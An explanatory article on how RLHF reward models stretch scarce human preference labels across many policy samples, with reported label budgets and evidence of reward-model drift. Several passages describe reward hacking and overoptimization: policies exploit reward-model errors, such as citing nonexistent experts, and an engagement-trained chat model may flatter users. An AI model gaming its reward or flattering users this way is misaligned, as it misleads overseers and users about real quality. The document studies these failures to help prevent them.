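# How many oversight labels reward-model training uses per policy update

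## How a reward model stretches a limited number of judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. People judge a small number of the system's outputs. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and use its predictions to score the far larger number of outputs that the system produces during training. Most of the training signal is therefore predicted human judgment. When the judges are scarce experts, it matters a great deal how small the share of actual human judgment can get before training goes wrong.

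The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to video games and simulated robots. Language model developers adopted it within a few years.

### The pipeline

The process starts with a policy, which is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Engineers have usually already trained it on written examples, so its answers are passable. They sample two responses to the same prompt and show them to an overseer, typically a paid worker or a subject expert. The overseer records which response is better, and this recorded judgment is called a label.

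Overseers compare responses because, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Christiano and colleagues also found that people were more consistent when comparing than when giving absolute scores. Some interfaces ask overseers to rate how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to "A" or "B" before training. Even when both responses are wrong, the label still carries information about which is less wrong.

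The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, the score. Engineers fit it to the labels and then start reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each one without anyone having to look at it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each response scored in this phase is a policy sample (older papers call it an episode), and each change of the parameters, computed from a batch of samples, is a policy update. Some developers later collect labels on the improved policy's outputs, refit the reward model and train again, and each such cycle is called a round.

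### From comparisons to scores

The link between a comparison and a score is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It turns the scores of two responses, r(A) and r(B), into a probability that the overseer prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The predicted probability that the overseer prefers A is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or 0.69. If the overseer chose A, the loss (the penalty that fitting tries to reduce) is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, and the fitting step widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the overseer chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31, about 1.17, and the step narrows the gap, with a push a little more than twice as strong. Over thousands of labels, these adjustments settle the scores into a scale.

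The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate who will win from the difference between two players' points. They also assumed that overseers answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. This assumption lowers the 0.69 to 0.67 and caps predictions at 0.95, which limits the effect of a careless answer.

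A reward model can stretch a limited number of judgments because it scores every response with the same parameters. Training on a label for one pair of summaries also changes the scores of other summaries with similar features, including ones that nobody will ever compare. Whether those changes are right depends on how well the model generalizes, which the label doesn't guarantee.

### Training against the score

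Reinforcement learning on a score works by trial and error. In one common version, the policy produces several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5. The update makes the last response more likely and the first two less likely, and has little effect on the third. Thousands of such updates can change the policy's behavior considerably.

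To keep the policy from changing too much, engineers often subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the quantity that training maximizes has this form:

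$$R = r(x, y) - \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy, π₀ the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. If a response is twenty times as likely under π as under π₀, the penalty is about 3β. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The penalty guards against overoptimization, in which further training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. A reward model makes errors, so a search for high scores finds responses that it scores too highly as well as good ones. These overrated responses matter more as the search intensifies. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

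Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a simple case in which the reward model's score equals true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed. If quality and error have equal variance, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in true quality. Such error would make true quality rise more slowly than the score, but quality would still keep rising. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so this kind of error cannot be the whole explanation. They could see the fall because they replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose score counted as the truth and cost almost nothing to obtain. A KL penalty did not help much in their setup. True quality at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty,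 so the penalty worked like stopping early, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### Why labels and policy samples come apart

A person needs minutes to compare two long answers about a medical question or a piece of software, and assessing a research plan can take hours. A conventional reward model processes a response once and outputs a score in a fraction of a second, and engineers can run many copies in parallel. Collecting more labels therefore requires paying for more human work, while generating and scoring more policy samples requires more computing. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications to language models, a training run covered 2 million episodes.

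The amortization ratio is the number of policy samples the reward model scores divided by the number of labels used to train it. If a reward model trained on 50,000 labels scores 1 million samples, the ratio is 20.

Many recent reward models are generative, meaning they write out an assessment before they give a grade, which takes much more computation than producing a single number. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models for multi-step tasks, calls such grading a primary bottleneck on training speed as this kind of reinforcement learning grows. Developers can relieve that bottleneck with more hardware, unlike a shortage of specialists.

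### The first large demonstration

Reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which was too much to pay a person to watch. So Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked in which clip better things happened. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and an experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

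On the simulated robots, agents trained with 700 labels did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 labels, the agents improved on most games and on some matched agents trained on the true reward, but on Qbert the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports that people judged less than 1% of the agent's behavior, while the conference version of the abstract gives about 0.1%. For the Atari settings, the share works out to about 0.55%, since each label covered two clips of 25 timesteps and 5,500 labels therefore covered 275,000 timesteps of a 50-million-timestep run. According to OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Learning from human preferences*, the researchers gave 900 labels in less than an hour for a simulated robot that learned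 to do backflips, while the policy built up about 70 hours of experience.

They did not spread the labels evenly. In the Atari runs they collected 500 comparisons on a randomly initialized policy before training began. After that they lowered the labeling rate roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6}$$

where T is the number of frames so far. The rate halves by 5 million frames and is down to a tenth by 45 million. For the robots the constant was 2 million, so the rate fell sooner, and a quarter of all comparisons came from the untrained policy. The schedule was a compromise. The reward model had to be decent from the start, or the policy would learn bad habits from it, but it also had to keep up as the agent reached situations that no early clip contained. With real contractors the schedule was only approximate, because they worked at uneven rates.

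The later labels were necessary. When the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same volley went on endlessly.

The authors estimated that 5,000 labels in these experiments cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and concluded that saving more labels would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion was reasonable for judgments any adult could make in a few seconds, but it does not apply to judgments that take a specialist an afternoon.

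### Too hard to judge, or too many to judge

Ye and Benton (2026) distinguish two oversight problems in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. In the first, outputs are too hard for any person to judge unaided, like a proof that no living mathematician can follow. In the second, a competent judge could assess the outputs, but the model produces them far faster than the available judges can read them.

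The amortization ratio, the number of policy samples per label, directly measures the problem of too many outputs. Hard outputs affect the ratio because they change how long each label takes. Researchers try to make these outputs judgeable by giving the human judge help, for example by having two models argue opposite sides. When this works, the label is usable but takes much longer to produce. Suppose a training run has 1 million policy samples and 1,000 hours of overseer time. At five seconds per label, overseers can produce 720,000 labels, and the ratio is about 1.4. At two hours per label, they can produce 500, and the ratio is 2,000.

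A reward model cannot correct judgments that are consistently wrong in the same direction. If overseers reliably prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, more labels will only make the reward model learn that preference more exactly. Stretching a limited number of labels is therefore worth discussing only where the labels are mostly right.

### Where learned reward models are still in use

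Much reinforcement learning on language models now needs no reward model, because a program can check a mathematics answer against a known solution or run code against tests. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats such checks as a complement to human feedback, which remains necessary for tasks that are subjective or depend on context. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this view with an experiment, mostly on small models, that varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and with an automatic checker they leveled off regardless of the prompts. Training on chat prompts scored by a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on automatically checked mathematics problems.

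Social chat still uses the classic pipeline almost unchanged. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, and the team fitted Bradley-Terry reward models to those rankings. The team also tried to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, which are available in huge numbers at no labeling cost. These signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, and the paid annotators' preferences remained the main reward.

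Developers tend to combine several reward methods when training general-purpose models. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes using fixed rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models for writing, role-play and translation. It reports that the conventional models were efficient and steady but easier to exploit than the generative ones, which were noisier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using automatic checks for logic and code and, where no check exists, a generative model that compares each response with a fixed reference.

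*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models, wrote grading criteria for tasks that are hard to check, and trained the policy itself to act as the judge, with only a minimal set of human annotations. If fewer human labels are used for the same number of samples, the amortization ratio rises.

People are still involved in the process. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". Lambert notes that the split between human and AI labeling for the newest models is not public.

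## Reported label budgets and the ratios they imply

Among the published pipelines that give enough figures to compute it, the amortization ratio (policy samples per label) ranges from about 0.07 to 400. Some of that spread exists because teams collected very different amounts of human judgment. The rest exists because papers define labels and samples differently, and for a single pipeline the choice of unit can change the ratio by a factor of more than thirty.

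*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the earliest large language-model case, used runs of 2 million samples. It trained its summarizers with 60,000 labels, which gives about 33 samples per label. For the lighter task of continuing a book passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels were enough for good results, which gives 400 samples per label.

### What counts as a label

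For each of those labels, a worker hired through Scale AI, a labeling company, picked the best of four responses instead of the better of two, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more responses. Each pick is in effect three comparisons, since the winner beats each of the others. Counted that way, the summarization runs had 180,000 comparisons and a ratio of 11. The 60,000 labels also include repeats. To measure agreement, the team sent 5% of the questions to five workers each, so the labels cover about 50,000 different questions, and the ratio per question is 40.

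When people rank several responses at once, the ratio of samples to labels depends heavily on whether a label means a ranking or a pairwise comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The training set had rankings for 33,207 prompts, so it contained between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, which the team dropped. Reinforcement learning then used 256,000 samples, or 7.7 per ranking but only 0.2 to 1.3 per comparison.

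The comparison count overstates the contractors' contribution because the comparisons within a ranking overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, and nobody has to judge that pair separately. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5, bits of information, while 36 independent yes-or-no answers could carry 36 bits. Because of this redundancy, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. They fixed the problem by keeping all the comparisons from one ranking in the same training step, so that each ranking acted as a single example.

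So there is a case for counting sittings, meaning tasks an overseer completes in one go. A sitting is also closer to what an employer pays for, though ranking nine responses takes longer than comparing two.

InstructGPT's contractors read between 133,000 and 299,000 responses to produce the training rankings, about as many as the 256,000 that the reward model later scored during reinforcement learning. The two sets contained mostly different responses. Most of the ranked ones came from models that OpenAI had trained only on written examples, and relatively few came from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning.

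Published comparison counts can differ even for the same dataset. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports 64,832 comparisons in its dataset. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), who reproduced that work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained their reward model on 92,858 comparisons from the released data. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) lists 176,625 for the same dataset, a figure that may include comparisons set aside for testing. According to Huang and colleagues, the original team trained its policies on 1 million samples, which gives about 15, 11 or 6 samples per comparison, depending on the count used.

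Label counts also don't measure how careful the labeling was. When choosing among four summaries in the 2019 project, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the hired workers only 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. For the 2020 summaries, OpenAI gave labelers detailed training and regular feedback, and the labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of two-way comparisons. The two projects had nearly the same number of labels (60,000 and 64,832), but the later labels were much closer to what the researchers wanted to measure.

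### What counts as a sample

Each policy sample is a new response, but not necessarily to a new prompt. InstructGPT used 256,000 samples on only 31,144 different prompts, or about eight per prompt. The contractors had ranked responses to more prompts than that. In the summarization work, Huang and colleagues infer that the 116,722 training posts were used about 8.6 times each. The responses differ from one pass to the next, partly because the policy has changed in between. But if the reward model misjudges a certain kind of answer to a prompt, each repeat is another occasion on which the policy may produce that kind of answer.

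One reward model can also serve several training runs. OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and scored all three with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. One run of each size adds up to 768,000 samples, or 23 per ranking. Trial runs to find good settings would raise the figure. Papers usually report the samples in a single run, so their ratios understate how much use a developer gets from a set of labels.

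Samples also vary in length. The 2019 book continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so 2 million of them came to 48 million tokens. In *Llama 2*, the responses that Meta's annotators compared averaged 234 tokens. If responses during reinforcement learning were about as long, the longest run produced about the same amount of text as the 2019 run from 204,800 samples, roughly a tenth as many.

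The figures from the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues need the same kind of conversion to fit the ratio. The runs had about 9,000 timesteps per label, but people compared clips of 25 timesteps, and a run of 50 million timesteps contains 2 million such clips. With 5,500 labels, the ratio is 364 clips per label, close to the 400 of the book-continuation task.

Some algorithms score many more responses than they learn from. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe one such algorithm in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the algorithm requests one comparison per prompt. The policy then writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, and the algorithm requests no comparisons for these. That makes 2,048 responses for 64 labels, a ratio of 32. But the algorithm uses at most four responses per prompt to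 update the policy and discards the rest after scoring them, so the ratio is at most 8 if only the responses used in updates are counted. The conventional method in the same experiments sampled two responses per labeled prompt, for a ratio of about 2.

Dividing labels by policy updates gives the amount of human judgment that supports each change to the model. Most of these pipelines used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that collects a batch of samples and then updates the parameters several times. InstructGPT made eight updates per batch of 512 samples, one for every 64 samples. The whole run had 4,000 updates, or 8.3 rankings per update. The 2019 summarization runs went over each batch of 512 samples four times, which makes about 15,600 updates and 3.8 labels per update. The book continuation runs used batches twice as large and had 0.64 labels per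 update.

### Rounds and running totals

When a team collects labels in several rounds, the ratio of samples to labels depends on which samples and labels it includes. Suppose a project has five rounds. In each round, overseers produce 20,000 new labels, engineers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and the policy then generates 200,000 samples. The whole project has 1 million samples and 100,000 labels, so the ratio is 10. In the fifth round alone, a reward model trained on 100,000 labels scores 200,000 samples, so the ratio is 2. If only the 20,000 new labels count, the fifth round's ratio is 10.

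Whether 2 or 10 better describes the fifth round depends on how useful the old labels still are. If the policy's responses are much like those it produced at the start, a first-round label is nearly as useful as a new one. Once the policy has changed a lot, the early labels describe responses it no longer produces.

### Llama 2, where labels outnumbered samples

Meta's chat models are the clearest case of a ratio below one. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different versions of the model and chose the better one. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches, and they eventually added up to 1,418,091. Public datasets bring the total in *Llama 2* to 2,919,326, although Meta used only part of the public data. (More than a million of the public comparisons come from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and about 33,000 are synthetic.)

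The final stage of training used PPO, with 200 to 400 iterations of 512 samples, or 102,400 to 204,800 samples in total. This is 0.07 to 0.14 samples per Meta comparison, or 7 to 14 human comparisons per sample. Meta released or tested the model in four sizes, and the ratio stays below 0.6 samples per comparison even if PPO runs for all four are counted together. At about 330 seconds per iteration, PPO for the largest model took 18 to 37 hours, whereas the annotators had worked through many weekly batches.

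The annotators compared responses from earlier versions of the model, so even with a ratio below one, the reward model had to score responses that nobody had judged. For this reason, Meta collected new comparisons of the latest version's responses before each round of tuning. The ratio of 0.07 to 0.14 is the number of samples in one stage divided by the number of labels in the entire project. If we counted only the last batch of labels before PPO, and that batch contained 100,000 comparisons, there would be one or two samples per label.

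The 1.4 million comparisons also varied in how useful they were for training. Annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. On test comparisons where they had marked one response as significantly better, Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the same response 81% of the time. Where they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure, it did so 55% of the time, barely above chance. Meta's researchers thought the clear-cut comparisons mattered most for improving the chat model.

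The reward model had already scored many samples before PPO, which was the last step. Meta trained five versions of the chat model with human feedback, and until the fourth it used only rejection sampling. In each round of rejection sampling, the policy generates K responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them all, and engineers train the policy to imitate the highest-scoring one. A round with P prompts therefore adds K × P scored samples, but engineers train the policy on only P of them.

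Samples per label were below one in the PPO stage, but rejection sampling may well have raised the ratio above one over the whole project. The ratio reaches one if rejection sampling added about 1.2 million scored samples. This would take some 120,000 prompts over all the rounds with 10 responses per prompt, or 12,000 with 100 responses. Both are plausible, since Meta's researchers examined how the best score improved with up to 100 responses per prompt.

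### The pipelines side by side

The fullest accounting for 2025 is in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a family of reward models called POLAR. Staff at the developers' company ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The researchers then ran one pass of reinforcement learning over 1.25 million prompts, which is about 8 samples per ranking if the policy wrote one response to each prompt.

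Each best-of-four choice, ranking or comparison counts as one label in the table. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures and cover a single training run.

| Pipeline | Year | Labels | Who labeled | Policy samples | Samples per label | Labels per policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, book continuations | 2019 | 5,000 best-of-four choices | Scale AI workers | 2 million | 400 | 0.6 |
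| The same, summaries | 2019 | 60,000 best-of-four choices | Scale AI workers | 2 million | 33 | 3.8 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Freelancers and labeling-service workers | 1 million | 15 | about 8 |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2022 | 33,207 rankings of 4–9 | About 40 contractors | 256,000 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| *Llama 2*, PPO stage | 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Human annotators | 102,400–204,800 | 0.07–0.14 | 440–890 |
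| *Llama 2*, rejection sampling | 2023 | Drawn from the same comparisons | Human annotators | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| POLAR (Dou and colleagues) | 2025 | 150,000 rankings of 3 | Company staff | 1.25 million | about 8 | about 120 |
| Online algorithm (Asghari and colleagues) | 2026 | 64 comparisons per batch | A simulator | 2,048 per batch | 32 | 32 |

The rows before 2025 describe models that their developers replaced long ago, so they don't represent current practice. Across these rows, the ratio fell because Meta bought far more labels than OpenAI had and because reinforcement learning runs became shorter, from 2 million samples in 2019 to 200,000 or fewer in 2023. Over the same years, the policies grew from 774 million parameters to 70 billion at Meta and 175 billion at OpenAI. The compute needed to generate text with such large models probably explains much of the decline in samples.

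The POLAR runs were even longer and trained policies of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Runs for all but the largest took about 48 hours on 32 Nvidia H800 chips.

POLAR and InstructGPT have almost the same number of samples per label, but POLAR has about fifteen times as many labels per policy update because each of its updates used 1,024 samples, compared with 64 for InstructGPT.

### The same training run with different label budgets

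Pipelines from different years differ in too many other ways to show much about how the ratio affects the result. Dou and colleagues provide a better comparison because they trained the same policies on the same 1.25 million prompts several times, each time with a different reward model, and tested the results on 20 benchmarks. The figures below are for one of these policies, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, and again assume one response per prompt.

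| Reward model | Parameters | Preference labels | Samples per label | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | – | 56.5 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 20 billion | Over 2.4 million, human and AI | 0.5 | 58.1 |
| Skywork-Reward | 27 billion | 80,000 from public sources | 16 | 58.3 |
| WorldPM | 72 billion | 15.1 million, mostly from public forums | 0.08 | 60.5 |
| POLAR | 7 billion | 150,000 human rankings | 8 | 63.2 |

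The policies' scores do not follow the label counts. Skywork-Reward used a thirtieth as many labels as InternLM2-Reward and produced a slightly better policy. POLAR used a hundredth as many as WorldPM and produced a clearly better one, and it also outperformed WorldPM with the other three policies.

The comparison has weaknesses. POLAR's developers ran it, and the reward models differ in size and underlying language model. POLAR also had an advantage during reinforcement learning because it scored each response against a reference answer written by a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. The developers tried giving the other reward models the references too, but those models worked better without them, and the table shows their better results.

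A second test by the same team removes most of these doubts. It kept the 150,000 rankings and changed only how the reward model used them. A conventional reward model trained on these labels raised the policy's average from 56.5 to 59.7, and adding reference answers brought it to 60.8. The full method reached 63.2, doubling the conventional model's gain over the starting policy with the same labels and the same ratio. It did better because its reward model went through an extra stage of pre-training before training on any human rankings. In that stage, it learned to tell whether two passages came from the same language model, using 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 models and training checkpoints.

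The ratio measures how far a team has stretched its labels. How far they can be stretched depends on what the reward model learned before training on them, so a ratio of 8 can work well for one reward model and less well for another.

### Labels that no overseer gave

Preference datasets have become much larger since 2023, but only part of the growth comes from people judging a policy's outputs. WorldPM's 15 million pairs come from public forums, where users reacted to one another's posts. A further 100,000 come from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Dou and colleagues write that POLAR needs 150,000 labeled examples while other methods need tens of millions. This comparison overstates the saving in human work, because nobody had to hire annotators for the forum data.

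Their figures for Skywork-Reward also need caution because they are inconsistent. The training data is 80,000 curated pairs in their description but about 40 million in their comparison of resources. With 40 million labels, the ratio in the test above would be 0.03 instead of 16.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta mixed human and automatic preferences when it trained its models to handle images. Annotators compared pairs of responses and rated them on a seven-level scale. Meta made other pairs without annotators by having a language model insert a subtle mistake, such as a wrong object or a calculation error, into a good answer from the existing training data. The original was the preferred response and the altered copy was the rejected one. A third kind of pair came from rejection sampling, with responses that were not selected used as the rejected examples.

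If a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt and a selection procedure keeps one, pairing the winner with each of the others produces 15 automatic pairs, so 10,000 prompts yield 150,000. None of these pairs adds a new human judgment. If a reward model made the selection, the pairs reproduce its existing preferences, including its errors. Adding them to the denominator would make the amortization ratio look safer without increasing oversight.

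Inserted mistakes are more informative than forum votes, because the developers usually know which version is right. But the policy did not write the altered answer, so such a pair is weak evidence of the errors the policy actually makes. A label here means an overseer's judgment on policy output, so neither forum votes nor inserted mistakes count.

Asghari and colleagues used no human labelers in their experiments. They simulated the choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the policy. Google had trained this simulator on real human feedback, but the ratio of 32 leaves those labels out. That is reasonable for a study of algorithms, since the simulator stands in for the human labelers, but an estimate of how much human judgment a finished model rests on would have to include them.

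Written grading criteria, such as those behind DeepSeek-V4, are harder still to express as a label count. A specialist might spend a day writing criteria for one kind of task, and a model could then apply them to a hundred thousand samples. The specialist has judged no outputs, so the label count is zero, although a day of expert work went into the reward. For these pipelines, hours of human work per sample would be a more useful measure than labels.

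### What developers no longer publish

Computing a model's ratio requires the number of labels, the number of responses each label covers, and the number of samples the reward model scored. In 2022 OpenAI published all three for InstructGPT, and split the ranked prompts into those from customers (26,584) and those from contractors (6,623). A year later Meta published the exact number of comparisons in its preference dataset, along with its PPO settings.

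Recent accounts from the largest companies tend to leave out at least one of these numbers. Asghari and colleagues give their algorithm's exact batch sizes, but not the amount of human feedback behind the simulator. They took their prompts from an internal Google collection and write that they did not intend to provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results. Anthropic's and DeepSeek's 2026 documents mention human labeling briefly, without giving a number that could be used in the ratio.

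Lambert notes that the split between human and AI labels is also missing for the newest models. Without it, even if a company reported training a reward model on a total of 10 million preferences, outsiders would not know whether people had made 10 million judgments or 10,000.

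## How a reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes

The amortization ratio counts old and new labels equally, although labels become less useful as the policy's outputs change. Policy drift, the change in those outputs since overseers gave the labels, can make a reward model less accurate even when the reward model and the overseers' preferences stay the same.

### Why training finds the errors

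Suppose overseers have compared 50,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy, and one response in 10,000 cites an expert who does not exist. Only about ten of the 100,000 labeled responses have this flaw, too few for the reward model to learn much about it. If the reward model scores such responses one point too high, the error would affect about one pair in 5,000 on test comparisons from the same policy, and nobody would notice.

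Training then makes the flaw more common. When engineers maximize the score minus a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, one extra point multiplies the odds of a response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If all other responses have equal scores, responses with invented experts go from 0.01% of the total to 69%. Real training runs usually stop before reaching this optimum, but they move in the same direction. Scores that are too low do less damage, because the policy stops producing the responses that the reward model underrates.

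*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, uses "reward-model generalization gap" to mean the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the old policy's responses, which were labeled to train it, and on the optimized policy's responses. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the old policy cannot reveal this gap.

More labels on the old policy's responses may not restore a reward model's accuracy on the new policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Training finds the parameters that best fit preferences on the labeled responses. Once the policy writes different responses, other parameters would fit better, but training would not find them even with unlimited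 labels on the old responses.

A toy problem illustrates how a reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes. Each response is a point on a plane, and the true reward is a wavy surface. The reward model, a network with only four hidden units, ranked the starting policy's samples accurately. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's samples fell quickly, and their true reward rose and then declined.

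### Batch-by-batch accuracy at Meta

CharacterFlywheel, Meta's AI character project, is the most detailed published record of a reward model losing accuracy over time in a commercial product. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and built seven versions of the chat model before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. For each version, they collected new labels on recent conversations and retrained the reward models on all the labels so far.

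After the launch, the team compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually on 10% of traffic each. "Engagement breadth" is the share of measurement periods in which a user engaged at all, averaged over users. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight versions improved on both measures.

In this project, the reward model's accuracy is how often it agrees with annotators about which response is more engaging. Engagement is not the same as quality, since people may keep chatting with a character that flatters them or wastes their time. Version 7, which was trained for engagement, scored 50.5% on a mathematics benchmark on which the original Llama model scored 68.0%.

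The annotators produced static labels by reading an existing conversation and judging the final responses. They produced interactive labels by chatting with a character and comparing two responses at every turn. The table gives the accuracy of four successive reward models on four batches of labels from late 2024. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Labels | Reward model trained on data up to | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
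|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | September 23 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| Static | October 18 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| Static | November 18 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| Static | December 29 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |
| Interactive | September 23 | 0.608 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| Interactive | October 18 | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.510 | 0.521 |
| Interactive | November 18 | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.546 |
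| Interactive | December 29 | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.669 |

The September reward model's accuracy was 0.725 on its own static batch and 0.572 on October's, so it lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing in 25 days. On interactive chats, its accuracy fell from 0.608 to 0.503, about the level of guessing. Each retraining restored accuracy on the newest batch, and the older labels remained useful. The December model was at least as accurate on September's static batch as the September model had been.

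### How much of the drop is policy drift

Part of this drop must have other causes, because the batches differ in more than the policy. Nie and colleagues drew new prompts from recent user traffic and changed the questions they asked annotators as new features and failures appeared. Versions 9 and 10 introduced image generation, for example. Some responses came from a fixed pool of models, and others came from prompts that experts had designed to rewrite a response. The team kept the annotation guidelines largely consistent, which removes one possible cause, although they did adjust them after a failed release.

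The table also fits gradual drift poorly. The September model's static accuracy dropped at once and then stayed about the same, at 0.572, 0.558 and 0.575. It should have fallen steadily if the policy had moved steadily away from its September outputs. October's labels also did not help with November's batch, on which the September and October models scored 0.558 and 0.557. This looks more like a reward model that has learned the peculiarities of the batches it trained on, including their prompts, annotators and sources of responses. However, November's labels did help with December's batch, raising static accuracy from 0.555 to 0.619.

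Disagreement among annotators makes such comparisons harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, the team had three annotators judge each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed, but its accuracy against one randomly chosen annotator stayed at 59.0%. A test with one judgment per pair can therefore hide a real difference between reward models. But annotator disagreement cannot explain the drop on interactive chats, because the December model scored 0.669 on the same December batch where the September model scored 0.513.

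Isolating the effect of policy drift requires keeping the prompts and the judge fixed while the policy changes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) did this on a summarization task, using a gold reward model (a large model whose scores count as the truth) as the judge. At intervals, the researchers sampled summaries from the current policy and measured how badly the trained reward model predicted the judge's preferences. In each stage, the policy's score first rose quickly, and once it leveled off, the reward model's error on the policy's new summaries went down, so the error did not simply grow with training.

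A judge can also stay accurate throughout a run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge model's rewards against an answer key on all 25,600 responses in a training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the judge never overrated the policy's answers on average. The run was short and the questions had definite answers, which makes this an easier case than judging which chat response is more engaging.

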